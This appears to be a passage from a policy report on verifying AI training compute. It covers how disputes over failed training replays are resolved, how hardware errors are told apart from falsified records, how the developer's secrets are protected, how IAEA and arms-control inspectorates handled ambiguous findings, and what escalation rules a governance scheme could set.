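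The search always finds a step that the two sides calculated differently, but it might not be the first if their states diverged, matched again and then diverged a second time. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, prevent this by combining each state with a hash of all the earlier ones, so that once two records differ, every later entry differs too. They prove that if at least one party is honest, the referee always accepts the correct claim. Their protocol covers inference, and each disputed step is the calculation of a single artificial neuron.

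### Training disputes with a referee

Srivastava and colleagues designed their version for a client who suspects a training company of cheating. An auditor repeats the training, and the company and the auditor each store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots of the two trees differ, they work down the trees until they find two consecutive checkpoints where only the earlier one matches. A judge with little computing power can then examine the training between those checkpoints and penalise the company for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm. A company that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

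The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run. For the hypothetical run, that would take the trusted cluster almost eight years, so a verifier could use the method only on segments that had already failed.

Arun and colleagues search for the diverging training step and then for the diverging operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Because hashes are short, they save time by comparing a whole series of them in each round. With 32 hashes per round, the parties in the example would need two rounds to find the step. In the first, they would find that they diverged between steps 672 and 704. In the second, they would rerun those 32 steps and hash each one.

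The parties don't have to hash every state during the original run, because they can rerun parts of the training if there is a dispute. If they save 20 checkpoints per round, they have to rerun less than 6% of the training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, those checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 checkpoints per round reduces the rerun to less than 1.1% but takes a few terabytes.

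Each party also hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The referee looks at the first operation where their records differ and decides as follows:

| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its connections to others | It checks which version belongs to the agreed model. |
| The input | It asks where the input came from. Only the correct one matches the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation that both parties accept. |
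| Only the output | It recalculates the operation. |

This requires about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Even the largest operation in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

The referee must know the agreed model, starting weights and training data, and both sides must trust its calculation. Honest machines must also produce bit-for-bit identical results, which rounding logs and RepOps have so far achieved only for fairly small models on single GPUs. At least one party must have calculated correctly, because the referee accepts one of the two results even if both are wrong. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend choosing parties that are unlikely to suffer the same fault, as they might if they shared a data centre.

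Such a procedure would protect an honest developer against a false accusation, since a verifier with faulty software would lose the dispute. But the referee would learn only who made the error, not whether it was deliberate.

If honest machines don't produce identical bits, comparing hashes would lead investigators to blame the first step with a rounding difference. *TAO* (2025) uses calibrated tolerances instead. The party disputing a result recalculates several slices of the model and compares the 1st to 100th percentiles of the errors in each slice's output with limits set for each type of operation. A fixed rule selects a slice that exceeds its limits, because two honest parties might otherwise blame different slices. The process repeats within that slice until one operation remains.

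All these searches need a series of intermediate states from both sides, and the prover may not have them. Saving the weights and optimizer state after each of the 1,024 steps would take about a petabyte per segment, so the prover would normally have to rerun the segment. If a one-off chip error caused the original failure, the rerun will match the verifier's replay, leaving no disagreement to search for, and neither will reproduce the recorded checkpoint. Only hashes made during the original run, like those in Liu and Sharma's record of every update, could show where the error occurred.

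### Widening the sample and using other evidence

To find out whether the failure was isolated, investigators should replay neighbouring segments and any that share a chip, a software version or a data source with the failed one. Failures that share a chip suggest a hardware fault, but such a fault is unlikely if the failures follow a data source across different chips. Investigators should also replay some segments chosen at random, because only a random sample shows how common failures are in the whole run.

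The verifier can also replay the next segment, starting from the weights it saved at the end of its replay of the failed one. If the result exactly matches the checkpoint recorded at the end of that next segment, the original run almost certainly had the same weights as the replay when the failed segment ended. This rules out a chip error that changed the weights and leaves a damaged checkpoint file as the most likely cause.

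If the cause is still unclear, investigators can use evidence from outside the training record. Network taps can provide hashes of the data that entered the cluster during the 42 minutes of the failed segment, and the prover must then produce that data for the audit. This could expose a false data record. But the taps would miss any data that might already have been inside the monitored group of servers, and Cankaya considers the much faster links between servers harder and more expensive to monitor.

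Power readings typical of an idle cluster would contradict a claim that training took place, but high readings wouldn't show which training it was.

Cankaya also proposes monitoring who enters and leaves the data centre and which devices they handle. If a technician replaced a disk shortly before the failed checkpoint was saved, investigators know which part to examine. Records of visits don't cover changes made remotely, so investigators may have to ask engineers why they changed a setting, though Cankaya's draft doesn't cover interviews.

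### Protecting the developer's secrets

Most of these steps need the developer's weights, data and software. In Cankaya's design, this material stays inside the prover's data centre, where three small clusters must agree on a verdict. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.

Glass fibre splitters copy each incoming message to all three clusters and are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. One-way links stop information from leaking back through the input cables.

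As the message leaves the verifier's machine, the prover's equipment converts it from light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a random time. This removes any information that the machine might have hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier's machine receives a copy, so it can check that the prover hasn't changed the message. The message might contain only the hashes that the verifier challenged if the audit finds no problem, or the hashes of the suspicious data if it does.

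The fast chips that replay the training are too complex for rival states to inspect thoroughly, so the design withholds the expected answer from the chips. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, but it could still return a wrong answer and make an honest prover fail. This is another reason to repeat a failed replay on independent hardware.

The design is a working draft, and important parts still need to be built and tested. Cankaya also leaves open whether every data centre should have its own auditing environment. A shared environment would mean fewer places to guard, but encrypted secrets would have to leave the data centre.

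### Why deliberate faults can leak secrets

A malicious machine can leak information even if it is never allowed to send a message. For example, the verifier could program its cluster to disagree with the others whenever a particular bit of the developer's weights is 1. A disagreement blocks the result, so the verifier can tell what the bit is from whether the result arrives normally. Cankaya therefore counts one bit of leakage for each such event, and proposes that the two sides agree in advance how often faults may occur before they count as suspicious.

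This fault budget has to take account of the number of audits as well as the number of faults. If a malicious machine could block any of 1,000 audits, the pattern of faults could reveal up to 1,000 bits. With a limit of three faults, the maximum is

log₂[C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + C(1000, 2) + C(1000, 3)] ≈ 27 bits.

This is more than three bits because the choice of which audits to block also carries information. Reporting only the total number of faults would reduce it to two bits, but investigators need to know which audits failed.

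Even 27 bits may be too many. Cankaya warns that leaking fewer than ten could have serious consequences, because the clusters handle weights, training data and customers' data. Every replay during an investigation is another opportunity to leak, so a verifier can't keep requesting them indefinitely. The budget also limits a dishonest prover, which could use its own cluster to block unfavourable results. But honest faults use up the budget too, so the two sides need to know how often these faults occur before setting it.

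### Could zero-knowledge proofs replace the facility?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could show that it calculated a disputed step correctly without letting the verifier's machines handle its weights or data. Creating the proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself according to Anchuri and colleagues, and at least 10,000 times as much according to Arun and colleagues. Arun and colleagues' refereed disputes require less than ten times the original computation, including the second party's work.

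Published proof times illustrate the gap between current systems and frontier training:

| Calculation | Model | Time to create the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory | Cankaya |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 | Cankaya |
| One training step on 16 images | Image classifier with 10 million parameters | 22 minutes | Srivastava and colleagues |
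| One step of low-rank fine-tuning | Language model with 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on an A100 | Peigné and colleagues |

These times are manageable for spot checks on inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could create about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

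Full training is harder to prove. According to Peigné and colleagues, no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Existing systems convert the numbers to a different kind of arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

Peigné and colleagues propose to avoid this by having the GPU repeat the disputed step and proving only that a random sample of the results is correct. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them misses every error with probability

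0.99^4605 ≈ 10^−20.

The proof would keep most of the model's design secret, though the verifier could work out its number of layers and approximate size. Peigné and colleagues estimate that the records needed for these proofs would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mainly because training would have to be deterministic. They think a proof of concept could be ready for deployment in about three years. The system doesn't exist yet, and they say they would have to redesign it if they hit a fundamental obstacle to proving the backward pass.

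A proof that required less computation still wouldn't show why a check failed, because neither an honest developer whose chip made an error nor a developer who falsified the step can prove that the step was correct. Zero-knowledge proofs could help more with supporting specific explanations. For example, a developer might prove that a recorded checkpoint differs from the correct one only in a small block, without revealing either checkpoint.

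### Worked example: a damaged checkpoint

Suppose segment 731 of the hypothetical run fails its check, and both sides use deterministic software that should give identical results. While the developer was saving checkpoint 731, a storage fault replaced a 64-megabyte block of the file with zeros. The developer then hashed the damaged file, but training continued from the undamaged weights in the chips' memory.

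1. The two sides preserve the files and the replayed weights. The hashes match, so nobody has changed the checkpoint since the developer hashed it.
2. Replays on two independent clusters produce identical weights, which makes a random error by the verifier very unlikely. The metadata turns out to be complete.
3. The developer reruns the segment and hashes the state after each step. All 1,024 hashes match the verifier's, so there is no diverging step to find. The disagreement is only with the saved file.
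4. The trusted cluster compares the file with the replayed weights. They are identical except for the 64 megabytes of zeros. A false learning rate or different training data would have changed weights throughout the model.
5. The verifier continues from its own replayed weights through segment 732 and reaches the recorded checkpoint 732 exactly.

The last result shows that the declared training leads from checkpoint 730 to checkpoint 732, so the damaged file isn't hiding any missing or altered training. Storage logs might identify the faulty disk, but investigators don't need them to accept the developer's account of the run. Beyond the original failed replay, the investigation needs two more, and these take about six days of computing on the trusted clusters.

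### Worked example: a false data record

Suppose instead that segment 731 fails because the developer used undeclared text from step 700 onwards and recorded other text in its place. The initial findings are the same. The hashes match, the independent replays agree, and additional metadata doesn't help. If the developer reruns the segment with the declared data, the rerun's intermediate states will match the verifier's, as they did with the damaged checkpoint.

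The recorded checkpoint 731 differs from the verifier's replay throughout the model. The verifier reaches checkpoint 732 when it continues training from the recorded checkpoint, but not when it continues from its own replayed weights. The developer therefore trained from the recorded weights, which rules out a damaged file. A chip error, an invented segment and false data all remain possible.

If the memorisation test shows that the model memorised the text declared for the first 699 steps but not the text declared for the remaining 325, a chip error is unlikely to be the cause. An invented segment is also unlikely, because the model trained on most of the declared data.

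The investigators next ask for the data behind the network hashes from those 42 minutes. Under Cankaya's rules, the developer fails outright if it can't produce this data. If it hands over the undeclared text and a replay with that text reaches checkpoint 731, the investigators know what the developer used. They can then compare the two replays, which first diverge at step 700. Both replays start that step from the same weights but use different batches of text. The referee doesn't need to recalculate anything, because only one batch matches the developer's original commitment.

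This proves that the record is false, but not that the developer falsified it deliberately. If the undeclared batches appear elsewhere in the committed dataset, the software may have delivered them in the wrong order after a restart. Replaying other segments that followed a restart should then reveal the same mistake. If the text isn't in the dataset at all, a mistake in the order can't explain it, and investigators would need to find out who supplied the text, who wrote the record and whether the false entry hid something that the rules prohibit.

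### When the cause remains undetermined

The hardest case is a single failure that nobody can reproduce. Suppose a chip error changed the weights during segment 731 and training continued from the altered weights. The developer's rerun and the verifier's replay match each other but not the recorded checkpoint. Peigné and colleagues say that a single such error can't be distinguished from an intentional change, and warn that a sophisticated cheater could make deliberate changes look like hardware errors.

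Investigators could judge such a failure more easily if they knew how common the errors were. Peigné and colleagues cite rates of one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 70 to 700 errors in the hypothetical run. The incidents detected at ByteDance and Meta suggested only two to four. The higher rates come from two papers published in 2021, before current AI chips existed, while the lower ones exclude undetected errors. At the highest rate, about half of all segments would contain an error, so a failed replay would be weak evidence of cheating. At the lower rates, even two unexplained failures in an audit of ten segments would be very suspicious.

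Peigné and colleagues suggest looking for statistical differences between hardware errors and deliberate changes. They expect hardware errors to be random and to coincide with known problems such as overheating or faulty memory. But no test based on these differences exists yet, and hardware errors may be less random than Peigné and colleagues expect, because the errors that Lei and colleagues detected at ByteDance recurred on the same GPUs.

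Other investigations may fail because the prover has deleted the original software or the defective chip is gone. They may also fail because the auditing clusters continue to disagree or further tests use up the fault budget.

Cankaya wants the prover and verifier to agree on a procedure that always ends by attributing the failure to technical error or malice, but technical evidence may not always be enough to decide between them. If the remaining evidence fits both explanations, investigators should record the cause as undetermined, along with the explanations they have ruled out and the tests they couldn't carry out. They should also keep the files, because a later failure on the same chip or a better test could reveal the cause.

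## How have arms control inspectorates handled ambiguous findings?

Arms control inspectors have dealt for decades with findings whose cause is unclear. The closest parallel to verifying AI compute is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Like a verifier replaying a training run, the IAEA compares a declaration with its own results, and the two rarely match exactly even when the operator is honest.

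### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant records everything that enters or leaves and regularly measures the stock. The gap between the records and the stock is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and then measures 108 kg, the MUF is 2 kg.

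The significance of those 2 kg depends on the plant. If the material stays in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other value needs investigating. In plants that process powders or solutions, the IAEA expects some MUF because measurements are imprecise. Similarly, when training is replayed with deterministic software, any mismatch needs investigating, but without it some mismatch is expected.

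In the 1970s, the IAEA used operating experience to work out how large measurement errors normally are. The expected standard deviation is 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA typically treats material unaccounted for (MUF) as statistically significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. It keeps the false alarm probability low, for example at 1%, to limit the number of false anomalies it has to investigate.

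Statistical significance doesn't show whether a loss of nuclear material is dangerous, so the IAEA compares the loss with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also estimates how long it would take to turn the material into metal weapon components, which determines how quickly inspectors need to detect a loss.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
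|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

In a large plant, a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) can go missing without exceeding the measurement error. Suppose a reprocessing plant balances its accounts once for every 1,000 kg of plutonium, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 10 kg. If errors follow a normal distribution and the false-alarm rate is 1%, only a MUF above about 23 kg triggers an alarm, and a loss of 8 kg would trigger one about 6% of the time. Balancing the accounts after every 200 kg, with the same relative error, would raise the chance of detecting that loss to 95%.

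A thief could respond by taking 1.6 kg in each of five periods. The IAEA therefore also adds up the MUF over successive periods. Random errors partly cancel out in the total, but a constant error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, accumulates.

For items in storage, inspectors measure a random sample. The number they need is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items from which someone could take the amount that matters. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief has to empty at least four to get 8 kg. Inspectors need to measure 44 containers for a 90% chance of choosing one of those four, or 16 for a 50% chance.

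### From a discrepancy to the Board

The IAEA uses different terms for findings depending on how serious they are. A discrepancy is an inconsistency within the operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. If nobody can find an innocent explanation, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that keeps the IAEA from drawing a conclusion about the state. Examples include a significant amount of material unaccounted for (MUF), tampering with the IAEA's equipment and a refusal to grant access. Non-compliance means that the state has violated its safeguards agreement.

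The model for these agreements, available from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out how a case can progress:

1. The IAEA asks the state to clarify its reports, and the state has to answer.
2. Inspectors check possible causes of the MUF during routine inspections. They can see the plant's records but can visit only agreed points in the plant.
3. If the information is still inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may cover additional records or places. It has to consult the state, which normally has to agree to the extra access.
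4. If they disagree, either side can ask for arbitration. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can declare the access essential and urgent and demand it without waiting for the outcome.
5. If the Board finds that the IAEA can't verify that there has been no diversion, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

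The Board can take the last step without proving that the state is building a weapon. The agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA doesn't have to find out what happened to the missing material. An arbitration tribunal can't review the Board's finding.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. Inconsistencies with the declaration began to emerge in July 1992, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

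Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, explained the findings on North Korea's plutonium in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993). The mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in the waste indicated that there should be some undeclared plutonium, and the declared plutonium indicated that there should be other waste. Blix compared the waste and the plutonium to "two gloves which don't match". The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but couldn't show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

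The IAEA didn't immediately treat the inconsistencies as proof of deception. Blix noted that reporting mistakes were common and that closer investigation usually cleared them up. The IAEA took more samples, asked for operating records and held talks, which resolved some minor inconsistencies but not the major ones.

Finding the waste could have settled the question. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September, North Korea let IAEA officials into a building it described as single-storey. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. Pictures of another suspected waste site showed that someone had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

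The IAEA first asked for informal visits to both sites, which it thought North Korea would accept more easily than a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected to the use of third-party information. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists names the United States as one source of that information. The IAEA answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it couldn't ignore other evidence about the sites. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets during an inspection.

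On 9 February 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of the two sites. The Board declared the access essential and urgent on 25 February, but North Korea refused it and on 12 March announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could not verify that the country had diverted no material. The non-compliance consisted of denying access, so the Board didn't have to decide how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

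Despite these findings, the inspectors did not get into the sites. In May 1994, North Korea discharged the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from establishing the fuel's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Later that year, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its known facilities, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. But 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the key issues. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, and the IAEA never verified the original declaration.

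Special inspections have remained rare. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) counted only two attempts, in North Korea and in Romania, which had invited the inspectors, and argued that North Korea's refusal made the IAEA hesitant to ask elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' earlier report *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* counted about half a dozen in the 20 years before 1992, so the number may depend on the definition. When Syria later denied inspectors access, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told VOA that a special inspection was an option but that he would keep asking Syria to grant access voluntarily.

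The North Korean case and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 also changed routine inspections. According to the IAEA, its Board insisted from 1992 on checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. Compute verification has the same two goals. In 1997, the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. States can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or military secrets, but it must still let inspectors resolve their question.

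### Iraq before 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. Blix now led the commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear questions.

In January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have contained about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February, Blix warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that unaccounted-for weapons still existed, though he didn't rule it out. In March, ElBaradei reported that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

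The US government drew much stronger conclusions. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council in February that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent. He also presented Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a uranium enrichment programme, whereas the IAEA found that the tubes were more likely for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

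The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found some old munitions but no new stockpiles. Iraq had carried out much of the destruction in secret and without adequate records, so it couldn't prove what had happened to the weapons.

The inspectors had correctly reported a gap in the accounts, but governments took it to mean that Iraq had a stockpile. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. That history made deception more plausible, but it didn't prove that particular bombs still existed.

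### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state start an investigation of another. Article IX encourages states to consult each other first to resolve doubts. A state that receives a request for clarification has ten days to answer. The requesting state can also take the matter to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can obtain further explanations and have experts examine them.

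In October 2021, 45 states used the clarification procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia answered with questions of its own, and the exchange didn't settle the matter.

A state can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before entering the site.

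By the end of 2024, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request amounts to a public accusation and may provoke one in return, and an inspection that finds nothing could help a guilty state by seeming to clear it. States have preferred less confrontational procedures. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the United Kingdom asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for technical help in identifying the substance. The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how well such an inspection would work in a real dispute.

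### The US–Soviet commission

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss suspected violations in private. The Commission also dealt with an interim agreement on offensive missiles signed at the same time.

In 1973, the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building unfamiliar silos, which would violate the interim agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet Union said they were underground launch-control centres. The United States continued to watch the sites and discuss them in the Commission. It closed the matter in 1977 because its own intelligence supported the Soviet explanation. The Soviet Union also used the Commission to complain about shelters that covered American silos during construction work. The United States denied concealing anything but later made the shelters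 smaller.

The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled compliance questions under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, could not force either side to accept a conclusion. In 1983, the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and said that its location and orientation violated the treaty. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, and only admitted the violation in 1989.

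A private forum was useful when both sides wanted to resolve a doubt and further observation could test the explanation. It also avoided the publicity that discourages states from requesting challenge inspections. But it had no independent inspectors to establish the facts, and each state decided for itself whether the other's answer was good enough.

### How far the comparison with AI compute holds

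If one laboratory's measurement of nuclear material is in doubt, another can analyse a new sample. The material also contains evidence of its past. For example, plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at about 4.7% a year (a half-life of 14.35 years), so the proportion of americium in purified plutonium indicates when it was separated.

A computation leaves no comparable material behind. A chip just used for a forbidden training run may look the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can replay the recorded calculation, but they can't measure the original one again.

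The closest equivalent to an isotopic signature is a model's brief memorisation of its recent training data, but investigators need the saved checkpoints to test for it. Other evidence, such as hashes of network traffic and snapshots of chips' memory, exists only if someone collected it during the run. Nuclear evidence can also disappear, as it did when North Korea discharged its fuel, but digital evidence is much easier to destroy. By Amodo Design's estimates, a 108-hour delay like the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be long enough to wipe many servers.

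The IAEA's random sampling method can be applied to training runs almost unchanged. If the amount that matters in the hypothetical training run is 10^23 FLOP, a cheat has to falsify at least ten of the 1,000 segments, and the IAEA's formula gives a sample of 206 for a 90% chance of including at least one falsified segment. However, replaying all 206 on the trusted cluster would take about 20 months, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh a container in minutes.

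The IAEA's approach to measurement error would also be useful for AI, but it relies on estimates drawn from years of comparing operators' measurements with the agency's own. Nobody yet has comparable data on how often honest training runs fail a replay or how much chip utilisation varies. In the hypothetical compute accounts, uncertainty about utilisation was large enough to explain the whole gap.

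It is also harder to decide what amount of computation matters. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, so 8 kg of plutonium can remain a useful threshold for decades. But better training methods can produce the same AI capabilities with less computation, so a FLOP threshold may need regular revision.

Graduated access fits AI compute well because a verifier can ask for missing metadata before asking to replay more segments or interview staff. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it. A trusted cluster inside the developer's data centre would serve the same purpose.

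## What escalation rules should a governance scheme set?

Most designers of verification systems for AI compute have left open what should happen after a failed check. Cankaya's design needs an agreed procedure for telling technical error from malice, but Cankaya asks readers to suggest one. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude dispute resolution and penalties from their comparison of proposed agreements, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets enforcement aside. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discuss enforcement only where it changes what has to be verified, as with chips that will not run without a licence.

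### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues go further in a short appendix on evidence that neither proves nor rules out a violation. They list five options, each more severe than the last:

1. The verifier asks for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for this.
2. It investigates the suspicious organisation, facility or activity more closely, for instance by sampling more workloads or interviewing more staff. Doing this everywhere would cost too much.
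3. It uses more intrusive methods. Tests that normally output only "yes" or "no" could reveal more, and people could inspect records that normally only programs see. The prover's own employees would look first. The verifier's staff would read the code only as a later step, because that would breach confidentiality.
4. In extreme cases, it demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
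5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the penalty with some probability.

Baker and colleagues argue that a closer investigation always resolves some of the ambiguity, because it either finds clearer evidence or fails to. Investigations also burden provers, which gives them a reason to keep good records. But a hostile verifier could use that burden to harass a competitor, and more sampling can't explain a single chip error that nobody can reproduce.

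The third option depends on how much a test reveals. A few kilobytes of output could expose an algorithm or some training data, although copying a large model's weights could take terabytes.

Partial penalties are meant to stop a prover from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. If each unexplained failure carried a tenth of the full penalty, ten would add up to the penalty for a proven violation. However, honest developers would be penalized too. If 5% of honest audits fail, as in the earlier invented case, an honest developer can expect one failure in 20 audits, and would receive a tenth of the full penalty if nobody could explain it. More frequent audits would be a fairer response to an unexplained failure than a partial penalty.

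### What two draft treaties provide

Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states in a dispute would consult each other and settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Its article on disputes sets no deadline and names nobody to decide if the talks fail. A state could leave the treaty if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

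*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much more detailed. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Before a run that needs approval, the developer would have to provide its code, data and an estimate of the computation. The treaty's technical body could refuse to allow the run if it didn't get enough access to the data.

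The draft also provides for challenge inspections. When the treaty's Executive Council calls for one, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another member state can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection, and no state has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

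The weak point is who decides whether to inspect. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China and could approve an inspection only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Excluding the accused state from the vote wouldn't work with two members, because its rival would then decide alone. It might be better to agree in advance on triggers, such as a replay that fails on two independent clusters, that would lead to an inspection without a vote.

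Because of the limit of 20 inspections, cases must also be chosen with some care. In the earlier invented case, only 16% of the provers that failed a check were cheating, so if single failures triggered inspections, about three of the 20 would involve a cheating prover.

### Responses to six kinds of failure

The table lists ways a scheme could respond to each kind of failure. Entries without a source are inferences from how the checks work. Baker and colleagues describe their options in general terms, so matching them to particular failures is also an inference.

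| Finding | Initial presumption | First response | Further evidence | Trigger for escalation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical divergence | A technical cause | Baker and colleagues: repeat the computation | Complete metadata, replay on independent hardware, neighbouring segments | More failures than honest runs normally produce | A new tolerance or a larger sample |
| Setup fault | Neither side is to blame until the source is known | Cankaya: withhold the verdict and investigate if the verification machines disagree | Planted errors, equipment logs | Cankaya: more faults than the two sides agreed to allow | The side that caused the fault repairs it and pays for the repeat |
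| Missing record | Cankaya: the prover fails if data behind a challenged hash is missing | A search of backups, with a deadline | Deletion logs, disk faults, access records | A missed deadline, or losses concentrated in one period | A fine, and the segment counts as unverified compute |
| False metadata | The record is wrong, but the reason is unknown | Baker and colleagues: ask for clarification | Records that the prover didn't write, replay with corrected values | The false entry hid a violation, or the prover changes its explanation | A correction, or a penalty for a false declaration |
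| Misrepresented workload | The declared purpose is unproven | Baker and colleagues: investigate the organisation or facility more closely | Data traffic, inspection of the program, staff interviews | Independent evidence contradicts the declared purpose | Baker and colleagues: a pause in extreme cases |
| Unexplained compute | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: the data centre must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation | A request for failure and maintenance logs | A supervised rerun on the prover's cluster | Gaps that together reach an amount that matters | Koopmanschap and Barten: power off hardware that the verifier can't check |

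A case can move from one row to another. For example, a numerical divergence becomes a case of false metadata if the replay passes with a different learning rate. The new row's presumption should then apply, but the deadlines shouldn't restart, because the prover could then delay the investigation by changing its explanation.

### How much proof each decision needs

No agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, as Harack and colleagues point out, so negotiators have to decide how much certainty they want and what they will give up for it. They need less certainty to ask a developer for a missing seed, which does little harm if the developer is honest, than to publicly find deception, which is hard to undo. The standards below are a proposal based on that difference, since no existing scheme has set any.

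| Decision | What the verifier should have to show |
|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | A check failed. |
| Replay more segments | The failure recurs on independent hardware, and the prover's answer doesn't explain it. |
| Limit the use of a cluster | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a continuing violation that could do serious harm before the investigation ends. |
| Punish a procedural violation | The prover had a clear duty and didn't meet it. |
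| Declare a record false | Other evidence contradicts it, such as a replay with different data that reaches the recorded checkpoint. |
| Find deliberate deception | Several independent pieces of evidence leave no plausible technical explanation. |

A domestic court could express these standards as probabilities, but rival states would probably disagree about the numbers. In the invented case, the probability of cheating after a failed repeat was 90% if 1% of provers cheat, but 48% if 0.1% do. An agreement between rivals should therefore specify which tests and results justify each decision, so that they don't first have to agree on how likely cheating is.

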